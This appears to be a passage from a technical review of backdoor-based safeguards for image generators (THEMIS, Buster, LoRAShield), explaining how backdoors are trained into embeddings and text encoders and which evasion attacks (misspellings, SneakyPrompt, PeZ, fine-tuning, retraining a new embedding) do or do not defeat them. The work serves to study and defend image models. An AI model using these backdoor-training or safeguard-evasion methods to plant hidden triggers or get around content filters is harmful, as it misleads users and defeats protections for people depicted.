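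*R.A.C.E* (Kim, Min and Yang, 2024) is the closest later attempt. During training, they searched the neighbourhood of an unwanted concept's embedding for a point where the model draws the concept again, then trained the model to suppress the concept there too. For nudity, this lowered the success rate of the strongest attack by 30 percentage points. But they altered the U-Net instead of the text encoder. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, applied a similar search to CLIP's text encoder, where erasing one concept takes about four minutes. Both groups tested unwanted content, artistic styles and objects, but not people's names.

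The closest evidence for names again comes from Farashah and colleagues, who gave two attack programs full access to the model and had them search for prompts that would make it generate the ten erased celebrities again. One program succeeded in 4% of 50 images and the other in 0.8% of 250. Such programs look for any string of tokens that works, however odd. Farashah and colleagues do not report a separate test with nicknames or descriptions that an ordinary user might type.

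## Censoring words inside a shared concept embedding: THEMIS

A backdoor in a text encoder stops working once the user restores the original encoder. *THEMIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) plants the backdoor in a file that the user needs. People who generate images share small files that teach a model a new subject, such as a particular building. THEMIS trains such a file so that the building appears normally in most pictures, but a prompt that also contains a censored phrase, such as "on fire", produces a picture of a red teapot. A user who deletes the file to remove the backdoor also loses what it taught the model about the building.

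### Learning a new word from a few pictures

The files come from textual inversion, a technique introduced in *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022). It lets people generate pictures of something the model has never seen or that is hard to describe, such as their own cat or a mug with an odd pattern.

A text encoder first looks up each token of a prompt in a dictionary that holds one fixed vector, or list of numbers, per token. Textual inversion adds an entry for a made-up word, $S_*$, and training finds a vector $v_*$ that makes the word stand for the new subject. This vector is an embedding at the encoder's input, whereas the prompt embeddings in the previous sections are the encoder's output.

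Training needs only three to five pictures, each paired with a neutral caption such as "a photo of $S_*$". It minimises the same error as the model's original training, but the encoder and the U-Net stay frozen and only the vector changes:

$$v_* = \arg\min_v \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y(v))) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $y(v)$ is the caption with the vector $v$ in place of the made-up word. Gal and colleagues started from the vector of a related ordinary word, such as "cat", and trained for 5,000 steps. Training took about two hours per subject on two V100 graphics processors. The new word can then be used in other sentences, such as "an oil painting of $S_*$".

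Gal and colleagues found a trade-off between fidelity, or how closely the pictures resemble the subject, and editability, or how well they follow the rest of the prompt. A vector far from those of real words captures more detail, but other words in the prompt, such as "oil painting", then have less effect on the picture. Splitting the subject across two or three vectors made the pictures less editable without making them more faithful. THEMIS faces the same trade-off, and its vector must also censor words.

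An embedding is easy to share because it is small. One for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is around 30 kilobytes, compared with more than five gigabytes for a fully retrained copy of the model. Wu and colleagues point to Civitai, a website with 12 to 13 million monthly users at the time, where people exchange such files.

Textual inversion is no longer the main way to share a person's likeness. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making pictures of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai. Most were LoRA adapters, which add small trained matrices to a model's layers instead of adding a word to its dictionary. Users had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times. Of the roughly 2,000 variants that the researchers examined in detail, 96% depicted women.

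### Sharing a building without letting it burn

In the main example from Wu and colleagues, someone publishes an embedding of the Eiffel Tower. Someone else downloads it, types "a photo of $S_*$ on fire" and uses the picture to support a rumour. The publisher wants to prevent this but still let people make artworks, app icons and snow scenes with the tower.

Making the image generator safer does not help, because the user can combine the embedding with any compatible copy of the model, including one without safeguards. Adding faint noise to the original photographs so that no model can learn from them would block every use of the subject, including those the publisher wants to allow.

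*PersGuard* (2025) also aims to stop models from learning protected pictures, but it puts a backdoor in the base model. Fine-tuning that model on protected pictures activates the backdoor, which might replace the subject with another object, while fine-tuning on other pictures restores normal behaviour. The method works only if the user starts from the altered model. THEMIS does not change the base model and restricts only what people can do with one shared subject, so a prompt for a burning house that does not contain $S_*$ works as before.

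Wu and colleagues assume that the user can type any prompt and switch off any filter, but can't train an embedding of the same subject, mostly for lack of suitable pictures. This assumption doesn't fit the Eiffel Tower well, because many photographs of it are online. It fits an unreleased product or a private person better.

### Training with normal and triggered examples

The publisher needs photographs of the subject, a list of censored words and a few harmless target images. Wu and colleagues used five photographs of the subject and two images for each target. Training combines two kinds of example:

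- A normal example pairs a photograph of the tower with a caption such as "a photo of $S_*$".
- A triggered example pairs a picture of the teapot with a caption that also contains a censored word, such as "a photo of a burning $S_*$".

The loss has one term for each kind:

$$v_* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y(v))) \rVert^2\right] + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t^{(i)}, t, \tau(y(v) \oplus w_i)) \rVert^2\right]$$

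The first term is the loss from ordinary textual inversion. In the second, $w_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ censored words, $y(v) \oplus w_i$ is the caption with that word added, and $z_t^{(i)}$ is the noisy latent of the matching target image. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

These terms play the same roles as the utility loss and backdoor loss in *Rickrolling the Artist*, but here the targets are images. Every training example must therefore pass through the U-Net, which makes training much slower than with text alone. According to the published instructions for reproducing the experiments, training one protected embedding on the original latent diffusion model takes 30 to 50 minutes.

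One vector $v$ can stand for both a tower and a teapot, probably because the encoder processes it together with the surrounding words. Training can therefore search for a $v$ that gives one result next to "burning" and another next to "snow", without changing the vectors for those two words.

### A cheaper way to train

The sum in the second term slows training, because every step runs the diffusion model separately for each censored word. With ten words, training takes nearly 5.5 times as long as ordinary textual inversion.

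Wu and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. One, which they found more suitable for Stable Diffusion, is to include only a random selection of the censored words in the second term at each step. The other mixes the two kinds of example at random and worked better on the original latent diffusion model. For each example in a batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws a random number between 0 and 1.
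2. If the number is below $\beta$, it uses a normal example. With probability $\gamma$, it also varies the caption by dropping or swapping tokens.
3. Otherwise, it picks one censored word at random and uses a triggered example with that word and its target image.

At the end of the batch, the algorithm adds up the errors and adjusts the vector. In this method, $\beta$ is the share of normal examples, not the weight of a loss term as in *Rickrolling the Artist*. Wu and colleagues set it to 0.5.

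THEMIS trains for 10,000 steps in batches of 10, for a total of 100,000 examples, about 50,000 of them normal. With ten censored words, each word gets about 5,000 triggered examples, and a single word gets all 50,000. Because the total is fixed, a longer list no longer means longer training. The drawback is that the target images come out less accurately, especially with a high $\beta$. This hardly matters in a safeguard, since the target image, such as the teapot, doesn't need to be accurate.

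A higher $\beta$ makes ordinary pictures resemble the subject more closely but weakens the backdoor somewhat. In the tests, changing $\beta$ affected the ordinary pictures much more than the backdoor, so the backdoor seems easier to learn than the subject.

### What the human judges saw

Wu and colleagues took four kinds of misuse from the content policy of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E: deception, sexual material, illegal activity and shocking content. The censored requests included fire, nudity, prison and traffic accidents. They tested each category on two models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the original latent diffusion model, whose text encoder is based on the language model BERT instead of CLIP.

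The researchers measured success with human judges instead of a detector such as NudeNet. One hundred people aged 21 to 30 looked at pictures made from triggered prompts and answered questions such as whether the picture showed "a photo of * on fire". The researchers did not tell the judges that the study was testing a safeguard, and added harmless pictures to disguise its purpose. The protection success rate is the share of pictures that the judges did not think matched the prompt.

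The protection rate counts every picture without the censored content as a success, whether or not it shows the target. Wu and colleagues give an example in which a prompt asking for nudity produces five pictures of a teapot, two of a clothed person and one of a naked body. The rate would be seven out of eight. Even an ordinary embedding has a protection rate above zero, because the model sometimes fails to draw what the user asked for.

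The table below gives the protection rates. It also shows how similar images generated from ordinary prompts were to the photographs of the subject, measured by the cosine similarity of their CLIP image embeddings.

| Misuse | Model | Protection, ordinary embedding | Protection, THEMIS | Similarity to subject, ordinary embedding | Similarity to subject, THEMIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Latent diffusion | 3% | 99% | 0.647 | 0.624 |
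| Deception | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 25% | 98% | 0.812 | 0.813 |
| Sexual material | Latent diffusion | 8% | 100% | 0.669 | 0.642 |
| Sexual material | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 47% | 97% | 0.850 | 0.796 |
| Illegal activity | Latent diffusion | 23% | 100% | 0.701 | 0.678 |
| Illegal activity | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33% | 95% | 0.733 | 0.761 |
| Shocking content | Latent diffusion | 2% | 100% | 0.707 | 0.666 |
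| Shocking content | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 14% | 100% | 0.822 | 0.811 |

This is much stronger evidence than the example pictures Struppek and colleagues give for nudity, but the task is narrower because THEMIS has to block a few words only when they are combined with one subject.

The judges sometimes disagreed. For sexual material on Stable Diffusion 2.1, a considerable number of them thought six of the pictures contained something the backdoor should have censored. Wu and colleagues treat such disagreement as a good sign, because even the doubtful pictures looked harmless to many people. But they also looked harmful to many others, which could matter a great deal to the person in the picture.

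The loss of fidelity was usually small. Similarity to the subject fell in six of the eight comparisons, most sharply for sexual material on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The match between ordinary pictures and their prompts barely changed. However, Gal and colleagues warn that CLIP similarity is not very sensitive to shape, so a slightly deformed tower might not lower the score.

*Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reported that protection rose from 2–23% to 99–100% in the four cases, and named the model as Stable Diffusion 1.4. The final paper gives identical protection rates for the original latent diffusion model and adds results for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The later label is probably right, because both versions describe the learned vector as having 1,280 numbers, while a vector for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which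 is closely related to 1.4, has 768.

Some similarity scores also changed. For illegal activity, the drop in similarity to the subject was 0.043 in the preprint but 0.023 in the final paper.

### Word order, synonyms and false alarms

During training, the censored word always came directly before $S_*$, but users can put it anywhere in a prompt. Wu and colleagues tried "on fire" at the beginning, at the end and in ungrammatical positions, and protection stayed between 99% and 100%. Protection was 99.5% for the prompt "Fire, $S_*$", which leaves out the "on" of the censored phrase.

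Wu and colleagues also censored a single word and tested synonyms that were not on the list. The closer a synonym's embedding was to that of the censored word, the better the protection worked. In some cases, the synonym did not produce the target image, but the picture still did not show what the user had asked for. They suggest that, as a side effect, the backdoor makes the subject harder to edit with words close in meaning to a censored one.

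This side effect helps against synonyms, but it probably also censors some harmless requests. Since "fire" alone activates the backdoor, a prompt for a fire engine parked beside the tower would presumably produce a teapot too. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that THEMIS censors too much and attribute the lower scores on ordinary prompts to this. They focused on harmful requests that go uncensored, which they consider the greater danger.

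Words less similar to the censored one are more likely to get past the backdoor, so Wu and colleagues advise publishers to list as many synonyms as possible. They argue that a request vague enough to avoid the backdoor is also unlikely to produce a harmful picture. The synonym test gives this some support, but it covered only words close in meaning to the censored one. The experiments don't rule out failures on prompts that only imply nudity, like the earlier one about a shower. The researchers write that they cannot prove the method stops every unsafe request, and they propose that a later version censor a whole domain of meaning, an idea that Buster applies to the text encoder.

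The list can be shorter when protecting a single subject. In the preprint, the researchers argue that only a limited number of words are harmful in combination with a specific subject. For example, someone publishing an embedding of a building might worry about fire and riots but not nudity.

### Why the targets compete

The vector has to hold enough information to draw the subject and every target image. It has only 1,280 numbers to do this with, compared with the millions of weights in the text encoder discussed in the earlier sections.

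In the preprint, Wu and colleagues censored "on fire", "burning" and "nazi" in one embedding and gave each word its own target image. Protection was 99%, but some of the targets blended together, and the alarm clock and elephant statue sometimes came out in the shape of the third target, a red teapot. The researchers explain that when a vector is too small to fit every image, it ends up as a kind of average, because that gives the lowest total error.

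Redirecting all the censored words to a single teapot would take up less room in the embedding, but it could also affect ordinary prompts. In textual inversion, pairing the same pictures with many different captions teaches the vector to ignore the caption. If many unrelated words led to the same teapot, the vector would start to produce a teapot regardless of the other words in the prompt. When Wu and colleagues made the triggered captions more varied, ordinary pictures looked less like the subject and arbitrary words began to activate the backdoor. Their algorithm therefore varies only the captions of normal examples.

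As a compromise, the final paper sorts the censored words into groups of synonyms and gives each group one target. With three groups in the same embedding, protection was 96% for words related to burning, 94% for rebellion and 100% for catastrophe. These figures are for each group separately, so they do not show what happens when a prompt contains words from two groups.

Wu and colleagues tested lists of up to eight groups of censored words, with 8 to 15 synonyms in each group. Protection stayed high as they added groups, but ordinary pictures resembled the subject less and followed their prompts less closely. Using three vectors for the made-up word instead of one improved the resemblance, and they recommend this for long lists. Unlike Gal and colleagues, they found that the extra vectors had little effect on editability.

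The choice of target image matters too. An experiment that appears only in the preprint compared two unusual targets:

- A plain picture of a logo or sign worked as well as an object, with 100% protection.
- The subject's own photographs worked badly. A prompt for a burning tower should then have produced an ordinary tower, but protection was only 67%, and pictures from ordinary prompts followed their text less closely.

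The second target would have been the most convenient for users, because a false alarm would still have given them a picture of the tower, much like the single-word targets of *Rickrolling the Artist*. But when the training target is the tower both with and without a censored word, training again favors a vector that produces the tower regardless of the prompt. THEMIS therefore works best when the target for triggered prompts replaces the whole picture.

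### Attempts to get around the backdoor

Wu and colleagues count an attack on the backdoor as successful only if the image shows both the subject and the censored content, and the model still works for normal use. None of the attacks they tried met this standard.

Simple attempts to evade the backdoor had little effect. Misspellings such as "fyre" and "neked" left protection between 89% and 95%. Adding random noise to the downloaded vector lowered protection to 93% at worst, and strong noise also ruined ordinary pictures of the subject. When the researchers instead added noise to the censored word's vector, the word lost its meaning before it could evade the backdoor. If an embedding had several vectors, deleting one damaged the depiction of the subject more than it weakened the backdoor.

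More sophisticated attacks replaced the censored word with a substitute that had the same effect. SneakyPrompt, a program that searches for prompts that get past safeguards, made the model draw fire, but the Eiffel Tower disappeared from the picture. Training a second made-up word to mean "on fire" had the same result. Prompts from PeZ, another search program, still activated the backdoor, probably because their embeddings were close to those of the censored words.

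Changing the model did not defeat the protection either. After the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on pornographic and other unsafe pictures, protection was still 96%, which they attribute to the fine-tuning hardly changing the text encoder. Protection was 98% on Openjourney, a popular variant of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The THEMIS paper also reports an attempt to remove the backdoor by generating normal pictures with the protected embedding and continuing to train the embedding on them. This had little effect because the pictures already matched what the embedding produced, so the error was small and the embedding barely changed.

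Wu and colleagues leave out attacks by a user who trains a new embedding of the subject, because they say such a user would have no reason to download a shared one. But in one of their own tests, the attacker trains a new word for fire. Someone with the skill and equipment to do that could also train a new word for the tower if they had a few pictures of it.

### Protecting files that others have already made

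THEMIS has to be part of the embedding's original training, so only someone with photographs of the subject can apply it. Wu and colleagues say that many people who upload embeddings may not know the risks, and that the sharing website should be able to add the protection itself. The website usually has only the finished embedding, so it would need a method that works without the photographs.

*LoRAShield* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method for LoRA files. A language model first lists five synonyms and five opposites of an unwanted concept, such as nudity. The program then edits the file's weights so that the U-Net's cross-attention layers respond to the synonyms roughly as they would to the opposites, while a penalty keeps the weights close to their original values. Editing a file takes about 14 seconds. In six tests with different models and artistic styles, NudeNet's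 nudity score fell from 0.28–0.74 to 0.02–0.13. The method does not apply directly to textual inversion, which produces a word vector instead of a set of matrices.

Another option is to trace misuse instead of blocking it. *Tracing the Misuse of Personalized Textual Embeddings for Text-to-Image Models* (Feng et al., 2025) puts a watermark into a shared embedding, and a decoder can later recover the watermark from images made with that embedding. This method needs no word list, but it detects misuse only after someone has made the harmful image.

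LoRAShield acknowledges that a determined attacker could use a protected file to generate pictures and then train a new, unprotected file on them. The same should be possible with THEMIS, because a protected embedding still has to produce good pictures of the tower for ordinary prompts, and textual inversion needs only three to five pictures.

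## Buster: using the meaning of a prompt as the trigger

The safeguards in the last three sections all depend on particular words or names. Buster, which Zhao and colleagues released in December 2024 and revised in January 2025, instead has a semantic trigger, so the meaning of a prompt activates the backdoor. If the training succeeds, a request for a picture of naked people produces a picture of a cat, however the user phrases it.

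Buster introduces a new kind of trigger. Zhao and colleagues also present it as the first use of a backdoor against NSFW content, but Struppek and colleagues had already tried one against nudity. As in that earlier work, the backdoor is in the text encoder and is trained with a frozen teacher and a student. Most of the new work went into the training examples.

### What a list of words misses

Word lists block some harmless prompts, such as those with the phrase "naked eye". One of Zhao and colleagues' test prompts contains the word "nudity" but asks for a harmless poster that says "No nudity in the gym or workout areas". Another, "Two dogs wearing no clothes", describes an ordinary picture of dogs.

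Word lists also miss prompts that only imply something harmful, like the one about a shower. The best evidence comes from I2P, whose prompts Schramowski gathered from Lexica, a website that stores prompts with the pictures people made from them. For each of 26 search terms related to hate, violence, sex and similar subjects, Schramowski took the prompts behind the 250 best-matching pictures. The search compared the term with the pictures, so a prompt could be included whatever its wording.

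A program that scores text for toxicity rated only 1.5% of the resulting prompts as toxic. Stable Diffusion still produced inappropriate pictures from the prompts 39% of the time, and a prompt's toxicity was only weakly related to how often its pictures were inappropriate. Schramowski concludes that suppressing "bad" words is not a reliable defence.

The prompt "Japanese body" often produced explicit images in Stable Diffusion, though neither word belongs on a list of banned words. Schramowski generated 100 pictures for each of 50 countries, using the nationality or country name followed by "body" as the prompt. More than 75% of the pictures for Japan showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35% across all 50 countries.

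This example is also awkward for a semantic trigger because "Japanese body" isn't a request for nudity. The nudity comes from Stable Diffusion's training images. To catch such a prompt, the student has to learn which texts tend to lead to harmful pictures, which is slightly different from learning which texts have a harmful meaning. Zhao and colleagues train on I2P, so Buster's trigger covers some prompts of both kinds.

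### Examples in place of a definition

In *Rickrolling the Artist*, the developer chooses a trigger and inserts it into the training prompts. In Buster, the developer instead supplies one set of prompts to redirect and another to leave alone. Nothing in the training defines nudity or violence, so the trigger is whatever difference between the two sets the student learns to respond to.

*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* uses a similar idea for an attack. It defines the trigger as a continuous region of meaning, so many different prompts activate the same backdoor. The attack changes the cross-attention layers instead of the text encoder. A semantic trigger helps an attacker because a defender can't find it by trying a list of suspicious words. It is a drawback for a developer who plants a protective backdoor, because the developer can't list what the model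 will refuse to draw.

The choice of examples therefore matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues collected them from three sources:

- The 4chan set has 500 prompts. Other researchers took 2,470 posts from 4chan, a web forum known for abusive content, and kept the most descriptive ones.
- I2P has about 4,700 prompts in seven categories, from 232 for hate to 930 for sexual content.
- The ordinary prompts are captions from a LAION collection of about 636,000 pictures that a program had rated as attractive.

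Zhao and colleagues used 80% of the harmful prompts for training and 20% for testing. In most experiments they trained a separate encoder for the 4chan set and for each I2P category.

I2P prompts often produce harmless pictures. Only 39% of their pictures were flagged as inappropriate, and Schramowski notes that one of the two detectors tended to flag harmless pictures too. A student that learns to redirect every I2P prompt will therefore replace many harmless pictures.

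Before training, Zhao and colleagues checked whether the original encoder already separates harmful prompts from ordinary ones. They computed embeddings for both and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar items close together. The two kinds of prompt formed clearly separate groups. This is encouraging because existing separation makes it easier for a student to learn a boundary.

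However, the plot can't show why they are separate. Forum posts full of insults differ from picture captions in vocabulary, grammar and tone as well as in harmfulness. A student could learn to redirect anything that reads like a 4chan post and still score well on test prompts from the same sources.

The December version of Buster used only these collected prompts. One of its tests gives some idea of how well they defined the trigger. Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each 4chan prompt five times with its harmful content and five times with most of that content removed, and checked the results by hand. They then measured how well the pictures matched the rewritten prompts, using the CLIP score multiplied by 100:

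| Rewritten prompts | Original encoder | Buster | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content kept | 19.92 | 13.83 | 6.09 |
| Most harmful content removed | 19.54 | 16.94 | 2.60 |

The score should drop sharply in the first row, because the pictures should no longer match the prompts. It should ideally not drop in the second row, but the drop there was more than 40% as large as in the first. Part of this drop may be justified, because some of the cleaned prompts may still have been slightly harmful. The rest suggests that the backdoor also affected harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

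The January revision added artificial harmful examples to the training data, along with pairs of prompts that have similar words but opposite intent.

### Generating more harmful examples

Harmful prompts are scarcer than ordinary captions. The hate category leaves only about 185 prompts for training, and in the December version redirection was also weakest for this category. Redirected hate prompts had an average similarity to the target of 0.71, compared with 0.79 to 0.86 for the other six categories. Quantity was not the only factor, since the 4chan set had just 500 prompts and reached 0.95.

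Zhao and colleagues generate additional examples with a method from chatbot safety. *RigorLLM* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that compares a user's message with known harmful messages. The known messages were too few and too scattered to cover what real users might write, so the researchers generated new ones close to them in embedding space. They adapted a technique from *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), which writes text that satisfies several requirements at once and was developed for tasks such as filling in the missing middle of a story.

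The technique gives every possible text $x$ a number called its energy, $E(x)$. A low energy means that the text fits the requirements well. The energy determines how likely the procedure should be to produce the text:

$$p(x) = \frac{\exp(-E(x))}{Z}$$

$Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because that would mean adding up the values for every possible text. Langevin sampling doesn't need $Z$ because it uses only the slope of the energy.

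The process is like a ball rolling through a hilly landscape, where each location is a text and the height is its energy. The valleys contain texts that resemble known harmful prompts. The ball rolls down into a valley in small steps, and a random push at each step moves it slightly off course. Without these pushes, every ball released from the same spot would stop at the same point, and the developer would get many copies of one example.

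Each step follows this rule:

$$x^{(n+1)} = x^{(n)} - \eta \nabla E(x^{(n)}) + \epsilon^{(n)}$$

The gradient $\nabla E$ points in the direction in which the energy rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the text toward lower energy. The step size $\eta$ sets how far the text moves, and $\epsilon^{(n)}$ is random noise drawn from a normal distribution. Qin and colleagues note that with enough steps and suitably shrinking noise, the results follow the distribution $p(x)$.

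The energy has no slope over ordinary text, because nothing lies halfway between "boat" and "cat". The method therefore works on what Qin and colleagues call a soft sequence, in which each position holds a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into proportions, such as 60% "naked", 30% "nude" and 10% "bare". A network can process this mixture by taking the weighted average of the tokens' vectors. Because the proportions can change by tiny amounts, the energy has a slope over soft sequences. With CLIP's 49,152 tokens, a soft sequence of ten positions contains 491,520 numbers.

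Yuan and colleagues set two requirements for their examples, similarity and fluency. A text should resemble the known harmful messages, and a language model should find it plausible as a sentence. Zhao and colleagues keep the first requirement and drop the second. The energy then depends only on how similar the new example's embedding $e_x$ is to the embeddings $e_{y_i}$ of the $n$ collected prompts in a category:

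$$E(x) = -\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(e_x, e_{y_i})$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly similarity counts. Suppose a category has only three prompts, $\lambda$ is 1, and a candidate's similarities to the prompts are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Its energy is −1.2. If a candidate some steps later has similarities of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6, its energy is lower, at −1.65. Under the probability formula, the later candidate is $e^{0.45}$, or about 1.6, times as likely as the first.

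Yuan and colleagues' procedure, applied to Buster's energy, works as follows:

1. Take all the collected prompts from one category of harm.
2. Start with an initial soft sequence.
3. Calculate the slope of the energy, move the sequence downhill and add noise. Repeat this for a fixed number of steps, adjusting the amount of noise according to a schedule.
4. Save the result as a new harmful example and start again, until the category has enough.

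Without a fluency requirement, the results may be unreadable, but this does little harm because no person has to read them. Yuan and colleagues do not convert their soft sequences back into words, since their filter uses only the embeddings. For Buster, unreadable examples may be useful. Programs that search for ways around a safeguard often produce strings of tokens that look like nonsense, and a student trained only on proper sentences might not redirect them. Without the requirement, the developer also doesn't have to run a large language model at every step.

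The energy function is lowest near the centre of a category, because adding up the similarities to all the category's prompts gives the same ranking as measuring the similarity to their average direction. New examples will therefore tend to collect near the centre, apart from the spread caused by noise. They should help most with typical harmful prompts and less with unusual ones, which are further from the centre. This is a limitation because the collected data covers the unusual prompts worst.

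Yuan and colleagues report that their filter improved with more generated examples and more paraphrases of the user's message. Zhao and colleagues did not train Buster with and without the generated examples, so their contribution is unknown. The closest substitute is a comparison of the two versions of the paper:

| Test prompts | Version | Harmful prompts: similarity to target | Ordinary prompts: similarity to original encoder |
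|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | December | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| 4chan | January | 0.935 | 0.946 |
| I2P, sexual | December | 0.826 | 0.908 |
| I2P, sexual | January | 0.762 | 0.933 |

The redirection became weaker in both cases. The encoder for sexual content now shifts ordinary prompts less, while the 4chan encoder shifts them slightly more. Other details may also have changed between versions, and these averages cannot show whether the January encoders handle unfamiliar prompts better, which was the purpose of the new data.

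### Pairs with opposite intent

The generated examples broaden the range of harmful prompts in the training data, and the paired prompts show where that range should end. Each pair has a harmless prompt and a harmful one that share most of their words, so the student can't easily tell them apart by vocabulary or tone.

One of Zhao and colleagues' test pairs is "Two running people wearing clothes" and "Two running people wearing no clothes", which differ only by the word "no". That word is harmless on its own and also appears in the gym poster. The phrase "wearing no clothes" isn't enough to identify a harmful prompt either, since it is harmless when it describes the two dogs. The student therefore has to respond to the combination of people with "no clothes".

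Buster uses the training loss from *Rickrolling the Artist*, but with collections of prompts in place of an inserted trigger. Harmless prompts should keep their embeddings, and harmful ones should move to the embedding of the target prompt, "A photo of a cute cat". Zhao and colleagues call the weight on the backdoor loss $\gamma$ and also set it to 0.1.

Suppose the training data includes the two runner prompts, and the teacher gives each a similarity of 0.25 to the cat prompt. The next table compares three possible outcomes, using invented similarities.

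| Outcome | Clothed runners: similarity to original embedding | Naked runners: similarity to cat | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither prompt moves | 1.00 | 0.25 | −1.025 |
| Both prompts move to the cat | 0.25 | 1.00 | −0.35 |
| Only the naked runners move | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.10 |

The third outcome has the lowest loss, and the student can only reach it by responding to the word "no". If the harmless batch contained a caption about a boat instead of the clothed runners, moving both runners to the cat would also give a loss of −1.10, so training would not favor the third outcome over the second.

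Based on the table, when a student can't tell a harmful prompt from a harmless one, leaving both alone gives a much lower loss than moving both, so training tends to let the harmful prompt through rather than spoil the harmless one. The strength of this tendency depends on the batches as well as on $\gamma$. In the December version, each step used 32 harmless and 16 harmful prompts, so one harmless prompt counted five times as much as one harmful prompt. But harmless prompts are only protected if they resemble something in the training data. A developer who doesn't want prompts for posters about nudity to be redirected has to include prompts of that kind.

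After training, Buster handled both runner prompts correctly. It also drew the dogs and the gym poster normally, and adding "running" to "Two people wearing no clothes" did not stop the redirection. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of excellent understanding, but their evidence is a small set of printed examples, as with the nudity pictures in *Rickrolling the Artist*. They do not report an error count over several hundred new pairs, which would show whether the student has learned how negation works or only some common phrases. They also do not compare the student with one trained without the pairs.

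In the December version, 400 training steps took 45 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The paper gives five minutes as the upper limit for retraining the encoder.

### Settings that made little difference

Zhao and colleagues tried values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 10. As in *Rickrolling the Artist*, higher values generally brought harmful prompts closer to the target but made the encoder worse at everything else, and 0.1 was again the compromise.

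Buster also tested three other distance measures in place of cosine similarity. For the 4chan prompts, similarity to the target stayed between 0.93 and 0.94. For sexual prompts, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.76, and cosine similarity gave the highest value.

An experiment in *SafeText* (2025), another defence that retrains the text encoder, supports using cosine similarity for harmful prompts. The experiment changed only the direction or only the length of a prompt's embedding. Direction, which cosine similarity measures, had more effect than length on whether a harmful prompt still led to a harmful picture. For safe prompts, both direction and length affected the picture.

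The second finding points to a possible weakness in Buster. The loss doesn't penalise the student for changing the length of an ordinary prompt's embedding, even though that could change the picture. Zhao and colleagues also tried mean squared error, which does penalise such changes. But they compared the alternatives by cosine similarity and ImageNet accuracy, which CLIP also determines using cosine similarity. Neither measure depends on the embedding's length, so the comparison would have missed any advantage mean squared error has in preserving it. Comparing pictures generated from ordinary prompts would be a better test.

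### Why a cat?

The target prompt, about a cat, is meant to replace the user's entire request. Zhao and colleagues write that any other prompt would work as the target, and they repeated the training with prompts about a dog, a bird and a car. The last two columns of the table refer to the encoder trained on sexual prompts.

| Target | 4chan prompts: similarity to target | Sexual prompts: similarity to target | Ordinary prompts: similarity to original encoder | ImageNet accuracy |
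|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.935 | 0.762 | 0.933 | 64.90% |
| Dog | 0.934 | 0.761 | 0.921 | 64.79% |
| Bird | 0.964 | 0.782 | 0.924 | 65.09% |
| Car | 0.947 | 0.764 | 0.923 | 64.39% |

Redirecting harmful prompts worked slightly better with the bird than with the other targets, and using the cat affected ordinary prompts slightly less. These differences are small compared with the gap between the 4chan and the sexual prompts, so the kind of harm matters more than the choice among these four targets. All four are everyday things that Stable Diffusion draws well and have little to do with the harmful prompts. The experiment doesn't test targets closer to the original request, such as a clothed person, which research on concept erasure examines in more detail.

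Because developers can choose any target, they can also use it to show which kind of harmful prompt was entered. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave each of the seven I2P categories its own object, so anyone who sees the image can tell which category the prompt activated. A company could use this to count harmful requests by category without running a separate classifier on the prompts.

The category sizes add up to 5,129, but Zhao and colleagues count 4,710 prompts in the whole collection, so some prompts belong to more than one category. If a prompt counts as both violent and shocking, training pulls its embedding towards two different objects. Zhao and colleagues show examples of the resulting pictures but do not report how often the object matched the category.

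They also mention a refusal message as a possible target, which would be clearer for users. Someone who asks for a painting of a nude and gets a cat may think the model is broken, and someone whose harmless prompt activates the backdoor by mistake has no way of knowing why. A written notice in the image would explain what happened, but early versions of Stable Diffusion are bad at drawing readable text, so the notice might not be legible. A developer could instead use a simple symbol, such as a stop sign, although Zhao and colleagues did not test one.

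### A cat in the library

Buster sometimes replaced the people in a prompt with cats but kept the setting, the action or the number of figures. The prompt "A group of strangers in a library reading books while undressed" produced a cat in a library, and "Three naked people were running" produced three cats running on a road.

Struppek and colleagues saw similar remnants of the original request with their whole-prompt targets. With Buster, the remnants look more orderly, as if someone had replaced the people in the prompt with cats. Zhao and colleagues conclude that Buster also picks up the other meanings in a harmful prompt.

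A simpler explanation is that the redirection was incomplete. The average similarity for sexual prompts was 0.76, so parts of the original embedding may remain. If the numbers for "library" and the tokens near it still contain some of their old content, the U-Net can draw bookshelves behind the cat.

The paired prompts may also contribute. The student learns to preserve "running" when the runners are clothed and to redirect the prompt when they are naked. It can do both by changing mainly how it encodes undressed people. One could test this by training one encoder with the pairs and another without them, then counting the remnants in each.

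Either way, the pictures suggest that the trigger can activate partially. A word-based safeguard has a clear condition, since a prompt either contains the word or does not, but Buster's student can compute an embedding anywhere between the original and the target. A borderline prompt may therefore produce an image that mixes the two, which also fits the lower CLIP scores for the cleaned 4chan prompts.

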